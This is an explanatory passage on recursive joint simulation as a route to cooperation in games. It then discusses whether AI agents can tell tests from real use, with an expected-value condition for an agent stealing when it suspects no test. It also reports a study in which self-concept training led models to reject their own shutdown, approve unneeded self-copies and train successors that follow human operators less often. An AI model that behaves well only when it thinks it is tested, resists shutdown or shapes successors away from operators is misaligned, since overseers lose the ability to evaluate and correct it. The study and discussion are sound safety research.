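| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

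Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both get 1 when they could have had 3.

Letting the agents first watch a simulation of themselves playing doesn't help them cooperate. Once they have watched it, they know that they are real and therefore that nobody will respond to what they do, so they defect. The simulated agents can't change this by cooperating.

In *recursive joint simulation*, the simulated agents may watch simulations too:

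1. Two agents arrive to play. With probability 1 − p, a device refuses to run a simulation and they have to act at once.
2. Otherwise, the device simulates the whole situation. The simulated agents start from step 1, so they may also watch a simulation, and the agents in that one may have watched another.
3. When the simulation ends, the agents who were watching see what everyone in it did, at every level. They then choose their own actions.
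4. Only the choices of the real agents, at the top level, lead to payoffs.

An agent that has watched m simulations knows how many levels there are below it but not how many there are above. A simulated agent sees exactly what a real agent would see after watching the same number of simulations. Its credence that there are n levels above it should be

pⁿ(1 − p).

If p is 0.99, its credence that it is real is therefore 1/100, however many simulations it has watched.

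Thirders and double halfers agree on this figure. An agent at each level has watched a different number of simulations, so no agent ever has to act twice in the same state of information. The dispute about Beauty's credence arises only when the same state can occur more than once. (Lewis's way of halving gives a different answer even here, which Kovarik and colleagues regard as unnatural.)

Now suppose both agents follow a strategy called *grim trigger*: cooperate unless someone has defected in a simulation you have watched. A has seen only cooperation. If it cooperates, the real agents will cooperate too, and the real A will get 3. If it defects, it gets 5 in the unlikely case that it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above will see the defection and defect as well, and the real A will get 1. Defecting is therefore worth

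(0.01)(5) + (0.99)(1) = 1.04,

so A cooperates. For other values of p, defecting is worth 5 − 4p, so A should cooperate as long as p is at least 1/2.

A simulated agent's choice causes what the real agents do, so A can cooperate without treating its choice as evidence about B's. A follower of causal decision theory can therefore accept the argument.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the procedure is strategically equivalent to a repeated game that continues with probability p after each round. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, because its agents act first and everyone above them sees what they did. The probability that the real agents have watched exactly k simulations is pᵏ(1 − p). In the repeated game, the round preceded by k others has the same weight when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

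Known results about repeated games therefore carry over, including the *folk theorem*. Under this theorem, if p is close enough to 1, an equilibrium can produce any achievable payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In this prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1.

The results needn't be fair. B could demand that A always cooperate, while B would defect whenever they have watched a multiple of ten simulations (including zero) and otherwise cooperate. B could threaten to defect for ever if A refuses. With p at 0.99, A would average about 2.69 and B about 3.21, so A would still do better by accepting. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use the device only when everyone gains from it, since they would have to agree to let a simulable agent act for them. That makes outcomes worse than mutual defection unlikely, but it doesn't settle how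 they would divide the gain.

A fixed limit on the number of simulations can also prevent cooperation. If the device never runs more than three nested simulations, agents that have watched three know that they are real, and defect. Agents that have watched two then know that cooperating won't lead anyone above them to cooperate, so they defect too. By the same reasoning, agents that have watched one simulation or none also defect. An uncertain limit avoids this. For example, the device might depend on a person who will eventually get tired of pulling a lever.

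### "Am I being tested?"

The procedure works only if agents can't tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle for an AI agent, because it receives its environment as a stream of bits and a simulation can supply the same bits. They are answering the objection that a simulated mind wouldn't be conscious and a real one could notice the difference. Simple programs already go through tests that they can't distinguish from ordinary use.

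In practice, whether an agent can tell that it is in a simulation depends largely on how closely it interacts with the world. Suppose Alice and Bob each want to give up to $100,000 to a charity, but only if the other gives too. Each writes a program that reads a list of numbers and returns an amount. A trusted third party, Cecile, runs the recursive simulation and makes the donations that the top-level programs choose. If Cecile's computer is secure, a program cannot work out from its list which level it is on. But if the programs had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. A capable agent might also run a randomly chosen experiment to check whether its surroundings respond as the real world would.

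Ordinary testing raises the same issue. Suppose an agent knows that a company gives it a task 99 times in tests and once in real use. It knows all the facts about the company's plans, but not which of the hundred runs it is in. "Am I being tested?" is then a purely self-locating question. If the agent doesn't know whether the company tests it at all, the question is also partly about what the world is like.

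Some proposals for keeping AI systems safe rely on this ignorance, because a model that can't recognise tests can't behave well only when someone is testing it. Suppose an agent would gain g by stealing money in real use, and would lose L by trying it in a test. If its credence that this is a test is q, it expects to gain from trying only if

(1 − q)g > qL.

When q is 0.99, g has to be more than 99 times L. If a clue in the prompt lowers q to 0.5, g only has to be larger than L.

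Such clues are hard to remove without making the agent less useful. For example, a detailed brief for an advertising campaign reveals a lot about where people will use the answer. Even if the agent doesn't know which computer it is running on, it may know enough about its position to influence what happens.

### Copies that care about themselves

The loss L affects a tested agent's choice only if the agent cares about it. If the company doesn't release a model that fails the test, the loss is the setback to the aims that later copies would have served. A copy that cared only about what happened to itself during the test might be indifferent to that setback.

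Recursive simulation depends on a similar assumption. Kovarik and colleagues suppose that simulated agents care only about the real world. If each agent instead wanted the highest payoff in its own game, real or simulated, it would always do better by defecting, because the punishment would fall on other copies. Cooperation between A and B therefore requires all of A's copies to share one goal and all of B's copies to share another. Kovarik and colleagues find it natural that a designer who cares only about the real world would instruct an agent to do the same. By contrast, the threat to Dr Evil works only because he is selfish.

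A language model's concept of "I" may affect what it protects. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models to identify "I" with one of five things: the model's weights, the running instance, the family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. They trained a separate variant for each combination of model and meaning, 25 in all, on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, what counts as the same self and when that self ends. They left out anything that expressed a preference or intention, so the training data contained no statement that the self should be preserved.

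Each variant nevertheless became more likely to reject a proposal to end the thing it had learned to call "I". On average, the rejection rate rose by 52 percentage points for the instance, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for the preferences and 8 for the goal. Resistance did not rise in general, and variants often became more willing to accept changes to the other four things.

Hao and Ho then asked about copies. In two of the scenarios, someone proposes to shut down the current deployment, delete its weights and give its work to a substitute. The figures are averages over the five models.

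| What "I" refers to | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts an identical copy as substitute | Accepts an unrelated model as substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The answers about whether a copy "is me" nearly repeat the training, so they are weak evidence of anything new. The answers about substitution go beyond the training. A variant that identified with its goal usually let a copy take over, much as either of two machines with a shared goal would let the other do the job. A variant that identified with its own instance usually refused, although the copy had the same goal and preferences.

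All these answers were choices between listed options in hypothetical situations. The models could not act on their choices, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once, so it is unclear whether the training would affect behaviour outside such questions.

Identifying with something that copies share also made variants more likely to approve making unneeded copies of themselves. The four kinds of variant that could count a copy as themselves did so 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 15% for the untrained models.

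In another scenario, the model had built a more capable successor and could decide how to train it. In 96% of cases, the untrained models chose a successor that would follow its human operator. Variants that identified with their family, goal or preferences made that choice only 41% to 46% of the time, and about as often chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves. The instance variants, which were the least willing to give way to a copy, still chose the operator 86% of the time. Copies that share a goal may have little reason to compete with each other, but people who don't share that goal may find them harder to control.
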